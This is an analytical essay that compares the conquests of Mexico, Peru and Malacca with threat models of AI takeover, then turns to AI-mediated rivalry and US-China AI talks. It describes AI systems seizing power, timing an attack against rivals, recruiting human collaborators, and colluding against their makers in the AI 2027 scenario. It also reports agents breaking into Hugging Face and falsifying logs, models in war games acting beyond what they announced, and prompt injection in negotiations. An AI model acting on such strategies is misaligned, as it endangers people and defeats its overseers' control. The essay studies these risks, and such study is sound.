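The conquistadors knew very little when they started. Cortés had heard rumours of a rich empire and learned the rest on the way. An AI that escaped from its training environment with only a few general ideas about its makers could do the same if it learned quickly.

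Finally, the conquerors were divided among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that had come to arrest him, those in Peru fought a civil war, and Afonso took Malacca against the orders of a rival commander. Kokotajlo concludes that several AIs could conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another.

To explain the Spanish and Portuguese victories, Kokotajlo imagines Cortés giving his equipment to 500 local warriors, training them to use it, and going home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. Something besides equipment must therefore have mattered, and he thinks it was skill in strategy and diplomacy. The Spanish and Portuguese had this skill because they had experience from earlier conquests that the people they attacked lacked, not because they were cleverer.

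He concedes that no AI will have practised taking over the world, but suggests that greater intelligence might work as well as experience. If he is wrong, he adds, and the conquerors had no advantage in skill, his conclusion becomes stronger, because they won with fewer advantages. This last step is doubtful, because if neither technology nor skill explains the victories, something else does, and an AI might not have it.

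Kokotajlo later added Japan as an example. He argued that it escaped conquest because the shogunate had been reading Dutch reports about the outside world for two centuries, so Perry had no advantage in experience. This fits the history well. He also says he correctly predicted that Japan's ruler would stay away from Perry, whereas Moctezuma and Atahualpa had met the Spaniards. But the shogun was dying when Perry landed, so his absence is weak evidence of caution.

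### The objection from disease

The best-known objection came from Matthew Barnett, who argued that the American empires fell because of European diseases. If up to nine tenths of the people died, a small armed band could take over what was left, and the conquests would show very little about what small advantages in technology or skill can achieve. Barnett added that Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no more advanced than the Aztecs and Incas. Africans had been exposed to Old World diseases for as long as Europeans had.

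Kokotajlo replied that no epidemic had helped Afonso, and that even the loss of nine tenths of a population to disease would not make much difference to the general point. If 500 men conquered a country of five million, they would be outnumbered 10,000 to one. If disease had first reduced that country to 500,000 people, they would still be outnumbered 1,000 to one.

This treats a society that has lost 90 per cent of its people as one tenth as strong. Barnett thought it would be far weaker than that, because its rulers, armies and food supply would collapse together. Their underlying disagreement was about whether a society's strength falls in proportion to its population. Kokotajlo partly conceded, and added the caveat "in times of chaos & disruption, at least" to his conclusion that small forces can make such conquests. After reading three long histories, he withdrew the caveat and said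 that his original claims had been correct.

Kokotajlo was right to doubt that disease explains everything. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520, after Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala and after the Mexica had driven him out of the city. The figure of 90 per cent describes the population decline over a century or so, and the first epidemic killed a much smaller share. But Kokotajlo relied partly on a book by William Prescott, who wrote in the 1840s and accepted Cortés's claim that he ruled Mexico for months through a captive Moctezuma. Kokotajlo took this as evidence that Cortés had nearly won before the disease arrived. Townsend and others now doubt that the captivity began before the spring of 1520. If they are right, Cortés controlled the empire for a few weeks at most.

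He might have done better to change the caveat than to withdraw it, because all three conquerors attacked places that were already divided, whether or not there was an epidemic. Peru was in a civil war, Moctezuma's subjects resented paying tribute, and Afonso found allies in local quarrels.

### Allies, ships and the expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo mentions the Indigenous allies and gives their numbers, but he attributes their support to Spanish cunning. Many historians now say instead that Cempoala and Tlaxcala chose to use Cortés against the Mexica. In India, a privateer captain named Timoji urged Afonso to attack Goa and joined the attack. In both cases, local people had their own plans, and a newcomer who could fight was useful to them.

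On this view, a very large coalition conquered an empire of millions, and the few hundred Spaniards in it ended up in control. This makes the analogy more worrying in one respect, because an AI might not need extraordinary powers of persuasion if human factions came to it for help. But some factions would have to be desperate enough to do so.

The conquerors also sometimes misjudged which outrages local people would tolerate, though Kokotajlo writes that they knew. Alvarado's massacre at the festival of Toxcatl set off the fighting in which Cortés lost more than half his men, and the Pizarro brothers' treatment of Manco Inca provoked a rising that nearly destroyed them. The conquerors survived these mistakes partly because more Spaniards kept arriving.

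He plays down this support from home and says the conquests were more or less complete without it. But Cortés's army in 1521 included survivors of the force that had come to arrest him, and men from ships that landed later. Pizarro's first reinforcements reached the coast within weeks of the ambush at Cajamarca, though they did not join him until April 1533. Neither man could be sure of this help, but an opponent who destroyed his force would still have had to face the next one. An AI that escaped from its developers would have no home country to send reinforcements. It might copy itself, but it would need a great many computers to run the copies, and people own those computers.

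Some historians also think the gap in weapons was much larger than Kokotajlo allows. In their view, steel, horses and ocean-going ships gave the Spaniards an enormous advantage, even though most of these were ancient technologies in Europe and Asia. The Portuguese had a similar advantage at sea. They made merchants in the Indian Ocean buy passes, which worked because few ships in the region could fight theirs. If these advantages were overwhelming, the conquests do not show that a modest one is enough to take over.

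Kokotajlo anticipated the objection that he had picked cases to fit his argument. He replied that three great conquerors from one corner of Europe within about thirty years could hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors had not made many failed attempts. He had also guessed from Cortés and Pizarro that there would be a third such story, looked for one, and found Afonso the same morning. But someone who looks for a successful conqueror will tend to find one. Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden, near the mouth of the Red Sea, in 1513, the year by which Kokotajlo says Afonso had completed his plan. The Portuguese who fought the Ming in China a few years later lost.

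Two failures in North America are especially relevant because their leaders had seen conquest at first hand. Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Four of them reached Mexico eight years later. Hernando de Soto had met Atahualpa in 1532 and received a share of his ransom. In 1539 he took more than 600 men, over three times as many as Pizarro had, into what is now the south-eastern United States, and held chiefs hostage as Pizarro had held Atahualpa. He died there in 1542, and about half his men survived.

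De Soto had the technology and experience that Kokotajlo credits for the conquests, but he found many separate chiefdoms rather than an empire he could take over by capturing one man. Spain had the same difficulty with the Mapuche. This suggests that the political organization of the people the Spaniards attacked mattered at least as much as Spanish technology and experience. The modern world has no single ruler to capture, although much of it depends on the same few suppliers of computing.

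None of these failures refutes the claim that a small force can "occasionally" conquer a much larger one, because one success is enough to establish it, and Cortés and Pizarro both succeeded. But Kokotajlo's examples do not show how often such attempts succeed, which is what anyone estimating the danger from AI would most like to know.

### Striking before a rival does

A later essay on Cortés and AI is about when an attacker would choose to act. The essay argues that Cortés could have waited for better odds, since Europeans were growing stronger in the Americas every year, but that some other Spaniard might then have conquered Mexico first. In the same way, an AI that expected to be much stronger next year might still attack now if it feared that a rival AI would first seize the data centres and other resources that both wanted.

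This pressure could be strong enough to make an AI start a war it would probably lose. Suppose an AI would defeat humanity with probability 0.3 if it attacked today and 0.8 if it attacked in a year, and let q be the probability that a rival takes over in the meantime. If it waits, its chance of winning is 0.8 × (1 − q). If it cares only about winning, and losing to humans is no worse for it than losing to a rival, it does better to attack now whenever q is above 0.625.

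This differs from the shifting-power problem that Fearon describes, in which one side attacks because its opponent is growing stronger. Here the attacker is growing stronger relative to its victim and fears a third party. Even if humans understood the attacker's intentions perfectly, they could not reassure it unless they could also restrain its rival.

The Spanish record supports the idea of a race. Narváez landed in Mexico about a year after Cortés, and Alvarado came too late to claim Quito. Cortés also had reason to hurry because he feared a treason charge.

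The essay also concludes, more hopefully, that humans might defeat the first AIs to attack them, since the Mexica could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently. The Mexica came close in June 1520, but the surviving Spaniards found shelter in Tlaxcala, new ships brought more men, and Cortés was back at the city within eleven months. People who had beaten off a first attack by AIs would therefore still have to deal with anyone who might shelter the surviving AIs, and with the rivals that were still growing stronger.

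The essay also predicts that AIs would recruit human collaborators and might treat them well to earn a reputation for keeping promises, since the Spaniards gave their allies lasting benefits. Kokotajlo says the Spaniards betrayed their allies and broke treaties they had signed. Tlaxcala kept special privileges for generations, but as a subject of the Spanish king, which gives some support to both views.

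The author lists several assumptions behind the comparison. Developers must have failed to give the AIs acceptable goals. There must be several AIs with conflicting interests, and some must expect to fall behind the others. None can be so far ahead that it no longer needs to worry about rivals or human resistance. These conditions are demanding, but any argument about a race between AIs would need most of them.

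### Incas, chimpanzees and bears

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, recalls hearing a speaker describe a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The talk made him wonder whether people would face AI as the Incas had faced the Spaniards, whose culture he describes as "incomprehensible and even awe-inspiring" to them. He feared that AI systems would reach conclusions they could not explain, and that people would then no longer be able to make sense of their own world.

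Atahualpa fits poorly with Kissinger's picture of people awed by something they cannot comprehend. Neither the horses nor the book awed him, and he entered the square because he thought he knew what sort of people the Spaniards were. Within a few years his countrymen were riding captured horses, so they did not find the newcomers incomprehensible for long. The game of Go is a better example of what Kissinger had in mind. The program AlphaGo beat the best human players with moves nobody had thought of, and Kissinger asks whether people could learn those moves now that they have seen them.

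In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) writes that systems with general intelligence would be like "a second advanced species on earth, more powerful than humans", and that this is scary. He considers this the shortest argument for worrying about AI, and adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans.

Carlsmith calls the argument "very far from airtight", and points out that people who compare AI to arriving aliens forget that we get to build these aliens. This is an important difference from the conquests, because the Mexica could not shape the Spaniards, whereas developers choose how to train an AI and can study it before they release it. But Carlsmith also warns that developers train AI systems to seem human, and that the systems may have reasons of their own to seem friendlier than they are. Friendly words alone would therefore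 prove little, as with aliens who say they come in peace.

His other reservation is that the comparison presents a new kind of mind only as a threat, and leaves out curiosity and respect. He tells of Timothy Treadwell, who spent thirteen summers among Alaskan grizzly bears and said he loved them, until a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. Treadwell mistakenly assumed that the bears felt some kinship with him. Carlsmith thinks it would also be a mistake to imagine AIs as blank, bored animals, because unlike bears they may understand us extremely well.

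### Who meets whom

In nearly all of these comparisons, AI stands in for the Spaniards and humans for the Mexica or the Incas. The writers want to know whether people could resist something stronger or cleverer than themselves. But two AI powers meeting for the first time, such as two states that each rely on advanced AI, could be equally strong and might not want to conquer each other. The conquests of Mexico and Peru are therefore poor evidence about such a meeting, even if they turn out to be good evidence about an AI takeover.

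The parts of the story about disunity come closest to a first meeting between AI powers, because Kokotajlo's rival conquistadors and the essay's competing AIs both have to deal with others of their own kind. But the conquistadors did not meet as strangers. When Narváez landed in 1520, Cortés sent letters and gold to Narváez's men and won many of them over before he attacked. He knew what they had come for and could make them an offer in their own language.

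## How far two AI powers meeting for the first time would resemble these cases

Cortés's men and Narváez's shared a king, a language and a home country. Two AI powers might share less than that, but they would share far more than Tasman and the people of Golden Bay did. How much they share depends on what sort of powers they are.

States or companies might confront each other with AI systems untested in real conflict. People would still make the decisions, and they might have dealt with their rivals for decades. Alternatively, AI systems from different developers might deal with each other directly, while their owners follow only part of the exchange.

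*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, moves from the first situation to the second. An American company and a Chinese one race to build superhuman AI, and their governments arm against each other. In one ending, the AIs propose a peace treaty under which a new, jointly designed system replaces them both and enforces the peace. The governments accept, but neither AI shares its makers' goals, so the real bargain is between the two AIs, and billions of people later die. In the other ending, the Americans slow down and build an AI they can trust. The Chinese AI still has its own aims, and it helps design a treaty that favours the United States in return for resources in distant space.

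None of the historical parties could have proposed the treaty in this fictional scenario, in which two AIs jointly design a successor. The successor would solve the commitment problem because, once it was running, neither side would have the power to break the deal. Cortés and Moctezuma could not have built a new ruler and inspected its design. Nobody knows whether two AIs could do so, since each would have to be sure that the other had hidden nothing in the design.

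The table compares both kinds of meeting with the seven encounters. "Holds" means that the new situation resembles the old ones in that respect.

| Feature | States or firms with untested AI | AI systems dealing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Prior information | Fails, except about the newest systems | Fails for rivals in general; unknown for a newly trained one |
| Common language | Fails: interpreters are easy to find | Fails for words; unknown for conventions |
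| Reading of signals | Holds for AI incidents, which have no agreed meaning | Holds in the few experiments so far |
| Verification of strength | Holds, and owners may be unsure of their own strength | Unknown: inspection might be easier or harder |
| Speed | Holds for talks; fails for cyberattacks | Fails: exchanges could take seconds |
| Number of rounds | Fails: talks go on for years | Unknown: many rounds are possible, but a system may forget them |
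| Third parties | Holds: other states and firms can gain or interfere | Holds in part: owners are like distant kings |

### Owners who do not know their own strength

American and Chinese officials have embassies, interpreters and a long record of past crises, so they are closer to the British and Zulu, or the Italians and Ethiopians, who had known each other for years before one side badly misjudged how the other would fight. Analysts can estimate a data centre's computing power from satellite photographs, but the photographs don't show what software runs inside, and developers can keep their best systems to themselves. Each side also has reasons to mislead the other. At a Soviet air show in 1955, American observers apparently counted some bombers twice because the pilots circled back out of sight and flew past again.

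In Fearon's account of private information, each side at least knows its own strength. Menelik could count his rifles and had seen his men fight. But a company that trains an AI system learns what the system can do by testing it, and the tests are not keeping up with the systems' abilities.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizons. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the American company Anthropic, at 320 minutes. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent although the models had not changed. In May it reported that an early version of a newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and said that its current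 tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. Performance in a war would be much harder to predict than performance on test tasks.

Owners may not know what their systems have done. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA, describes how nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026. The agents falsified logs to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI says it did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing would have spent those four days looking for an attacker, and nobody in Washington could have truthfully explained what had happened.

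Uncertainty about one's own strength does not by itself cause war. Suppose A has an untested cyberweapon and would win a war with probability 0.9 if it works and 0.3 if it fails, and that each side would lose a tenth of the value of what is in dispute by fighting. If both sides think the weapon has an even chance of working, both put A's chance of winning at 0.6, and any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is acceptable to both. But if A is 90 per cent sure that the weapon works and B is 90 per cent sure that it does not, A puts its chance of winning at 0.84 and B puts it at 0.36. A would then demand a share of at least 0.74 and B would concede at most 0.46, so no division satisfies both.

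Testing normally makes such estimates converge, but A cannot easily test this weapon in front of B, because once B has seen how it works, B can repair the weakness it exploits. The Japanese had the same problem in 1904, when the best evidence of their strength was their plan of attack. A could instead show B results from a neutral test, but only if both accept the test and it can still measure the system.

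### Does AI competition make war more likely?

The argument that AI could lead to war uses both of Fearon's explanations. Secrecy about AI systems makes it more likely that two states will disagree about their odds of winning. The commitment problem is worse. Suppose that the first state to build vastly superhuman AI could disarm everyone else, perhaps by finding its rivals' nuclear missiles before they could launch. Nothing would then hold it to its earlier promises. Its rivals might be happy to live beside it if it shared its wealth and left them alone, but they would have to rely on its goodwill, so they might attack while they still could.

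The argument for attacking early depends on how the risk of waiting compares with the losses from war. Suppose A and B have equal shares of a prize worth 1. If B waits, there is a probability d that A's AI gives A a decisive lead and B loses everything. Otherwise the shares stay equal, so waiting is worth 0.5 × (1 − d) to B. If B attacks now, it has an even chance of winning everything but loses c in the war either way, so attacking is worth 0.5 − c. B does better to attack if d is greater than 2c. If c is 0.1, d has to exceed one in five. If B expects a nuclear war with losses of 0.4, d has to exceed four in five.

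The relevant probability is the one B assigns to a decisive lead, whether or not B is right. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes President Trump saying at a press conference in November that "whoever wins SI wins". SI stands for super intelligence, his administration's name for AI. A Chinese official who takes this literally has a reason to put d high.

One reply is that perhaps no state will get that far ahead. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, says the United States leads but China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. If China could match any American breakthrough within months, d would be small. Another reply is that nuclear weapons make c very large. Only the United States had them between 1945 and 1949, and neither it nor the Soviet Union started a war over this, although the early American arsenal was small and could not have disarmed the Soviet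 Union in a single strike.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue instead that states can deter one another from bidding for dominance by threatening to sabotage AI projects, starting with cyberattacks that fall well short of war. This works only if the leading state believes the threat and holds back. If it carries on, sabotage that does the saboteur little harm lowers c, which makes an attack more tempting. The saboteur also has to know how close its rival is to a breakthrough, and METR's difficulties suggest that even the rival might not know.

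Accurate knowledge of each other's systems would help by bringing the two sides' estimates of the odds closer together. But a state that learned its rival was nearer to a decisive lead than it had thought would have more reason to attack at once. To remove that reason, the leader would need a way to bind itself, such as training its AI to refuse to help subdue other countries and letting rivals check the training. Nobody has yet shown that outsiders, or even the owner, could check such training reliably.

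The danger this argument describes is therefore real only if AI gives one power a decisive lead, and nobody knows whether it will. Cetshwayo's kingdom bordered an industrial empire that already had such a lead, whereas China and the United States can still do each other enormous harm.

### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to pit models from different developers against each other. In *AI Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

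Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and privately chose an action that could differ from it. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Now and then the program replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side that had the accident knew about it.

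At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice because of the accident rule, after choosing options that were already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when losing.

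The models' actions matched their announcements about 70 per cent of the time, but each model's mismatches followed a different pattern. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but once nuclear weapons were involved, it usually did more than it had announced. Gemini went beyond its announcements at every level. GPT-5.2 concluded that Claude's side either could not foresee how others would interpret its choices or could not control its own escalation, although Claude's recorded reasoning suggests that the gaps were deliberate. This is the opposite of the mistake Jervis expected, which was to see a plan behind an opponent's muddle.

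Experience also misled the models. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no deadline and lost all four it played against the other models. In games with a fixed end, it won six of eight, often by striking late. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it said just before GPT-5.2 launched its last and heaviest strike. In one of them, Gemini noted that the habit might conceal preparations for a strike, but still forecast something milder. The guards at Edo Bay who remembered Biddle's restraint had also expected the next American commander to behave as he had.

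These results come from a small number of games, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of each deadline from that of the scenario it belonged to. The models may also have taken risks in a simulation that they would not take elsewhere. Both sides knew from the start who the players were, had a description of the opposing leader and chose from the same list of moves, so their misreadings resemble those of two old rivals more than those of strangers. A meeting without this shared information and rules could go worse, or the models might be more cautious because they knew less.

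Payne also describes earlier experiments. In one, he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros had models make nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated games where each player could cooperate or cheat. Google's model exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even with players who punished it for doing so. In another, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than human experts and did not account for differences between opponents.

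### Shared text and unshared conventions

All these models learned from enormous collections of text, including many of the same public web pages and books. They can explain what a white flag means and discuss Perry, the Melian dialogue and Fearon. No two societies in a first encounter had anything like this in common, so AI systems might seem to start with a shared strategic frame.

There is evidence that AI models make similar judgements. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random mistakes on questions with four possible answers would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies.

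In the bargaining model, two sides that make the same mistake can still agree on a division, for example if both put A's chance of winning at 0.8 when it is really 0.5. AI systems that learned their ideas of war from the same books are therefore less likely than the Incas and Spaniards to fight because of differing priors.

AI powers may still have different conventions, because developers train each model further in their own way after it has learned from general text. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, describes a small demonstration in which some copies of a language model were trained on American driving conventions and others on Indian ones, then had to share a road. Pairs with different training failed to coordinate in more than three quarters of trials, while models without the extra training failed in about one in twenty. The drivers spoke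 the same language and both wanted to avoid a collision, but they differed in which side to move to.

The report distinguishes this kind of failure, miscoordination, from conflict, in which the systems have different goals, and from collusion, in which they cooperate against people's interests. The bargain in *AI 2027* is collusion. The historical cases offer little guidance on collusion, although Cortés's success with Narváez's men comes close to it.

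In Payne's games the models used the same vocabulary of credibility, resolve and restraint, but an announcement meant something different from each of them. Once nuclear weapons were involved, Claude did at least as much as it announced. GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced or less, and Gemini's announcements were a poor guide to its actions at any level of escalation. GPT-5.2 described one round of nuclear strikes as "controlled" and "strictly limited". An opponent that knows what those words mean could still badly misjudge what is coming.

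A shared language may therefore hide differences in understanding. Tasman knew that he could not understand the men in the canoes, and he doubled the watch. Menelik and Antonelli each had a clear text, and Menelik took months to learn that the Italians were using a different one. Two AI systems that trust their common vocabulary could make Menelik's mistake, and they would probably discover it only when one of them acted on the words.

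A message can also manipulate an AI system in a way that a speech or a cup of beer could not manipulate a person. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, reports on more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents that followed instructions written by people. Agents that behaved warmly did better, as people often do. But some agents used prompt injection, putting commands into a message in the hope that the receiving model would obey them. An AI system that receives a message from a stranger therefore has to consider whether it is safe to read.

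### Copies, speed and owners

An AI system could prepare for a meeting in a way no ambassador could, by rehearsing the negotiation thousands of times with a copy of its rival. This is possible when the rival's developer publishes its models for anyone to run, as some do, including several Chinese companies. Moctezuma's painters could record how many men Cortés had, but Moctezuma could not test in advance how Cortés would respond to an offer of gold. Rehearsal would help less if the rival system were secret, or if its developer had changed it the week before the meeting.

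Two AI systems could also exchange hundreds of messages in the time it took Valverde to cross the square at Cajamarca. In principle this gives them the many rounds that Wendt thought two strangers needed to build trust. The extra rounds help only if the systems remember them, and a system that starts each conversation afresh may not. Memory can also affect how long conflicts last. Acemoglu and Wolitzky found that in their repeated game a single misread act can start a conflict that never ends, but if the players have limited memory, conflicts die out and later recur.

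Frere was able to start a war that London opposed because letters travelled slowly. An AI negotiator could move too fast for anyone to follow, leaving its government just as far behind events. The government could slow it down and require approval for every step, but would then lose some of the advantage of using it.

### Washington and Beijing try to agree beforehand

Japan had years of Dutch reports to prepare it for Perry, while the United States and China are trying to prepare for AI by talking to each other. Their first attempt, a 2024 meeting in Switzerland, went badly. The Americans raised the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegates dismissed it as almost theoretical and turned to American limits on chip exports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser,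 said the Chinese see any American proposal to restrict a capability as a trap.

The two governments had also sent different kinds of delegates, with technical experts from the American side and political and foreign policy officials from the Chinese side, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. A likely reason, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, is that Beijing saw the talks as part of a wider effort to steady relations, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington saw them as a way to manage particular risks. Each side could easily have taken the other's choice of delegates as a lack of seriousness. That November, however, the two presidents agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

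Talks resumed in 2026, when Mythos's ability to break into computer systems alarmed both governments. In May, after Trump visited Beijing, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue. Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side in the first official talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expected the two sides to begin by agreeing on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier AI model.

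On 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents. The next day the Chinese State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House promised another exchange by November, and the State Council promised one in November. These differences are trivial compared with those in the Treaty of Wuchale, but they arose even in a three-sentence announcement. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI.

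The channel addresses a problem that Acemoglu and Wolitzky identify. In their repeated game, a peaceful act sometimes looks hostile. If both players can see that this has happened, they eventually return to cooperation. But if only the receiver sees the false signal, the sender doesn't know why its rival has turned hostile and responds in kind, and the two can stay in conflict permanently. This can happen fairly often even when false signals are very rare. An AI that attacks a foreign network by accident creates such a signal. A paper from CISS, a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals who deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake such an incident for deliberate escalation.

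A state could use the channel to say that an attack was an accident, but a state that had attacked on purpose would say the same. The message would be more believable if it came before the victim had noticed anything, or with records that the victim could check. OpenAI could not have given such an early warning about Hugging Face, because it did not yet know that its agents were responsible. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first have to require AI companies to report serious incidents at home, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other.

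Other proposals address how to keep the channel working. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* recommends regular meetings on a narrow subject, modelled on the agreement under which American and Chinese naval officers discuss encounters at sea. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to test models and set thresholds, the presidents' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". Military contacts between the two countries give reason for caution, since China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

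By November 2026 most details of the US-China AI dialogue were still missing. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, reports a speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare how they test models before release, which would bear directly on the difficulty of judging each other's strength. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the round due that month had not yet taken place. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Another article from Tsinghua CISS criticises China for not publishing its own agenda, so that the United States has proposed many of the topics.

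Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If both countries kept to this, it would slow the fastest kind of escalation. They would also give up a possible advantage, because survey experiments that Payne cites suggest that nuclear threats are more believable when an automated system backs them.

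Nobody outside the room can tell whether the Chinese understood the agreement in the same way. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither side put it in a written statement. In the Chinese account, published in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, with no mention of military operations. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* noted that Washington had not yet published its own account. Three days before the meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. Bessent insisted that the military agreement had nothing to do with competition, but officials who already saw American proposals as a trap may not believe him.

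TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and that they haven't yet decided which operations count as major. A Czech article, Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, asks whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve a whole operation once. An officer who approved a plan and let software choose the targets would comply with the agreement only under the second reading.
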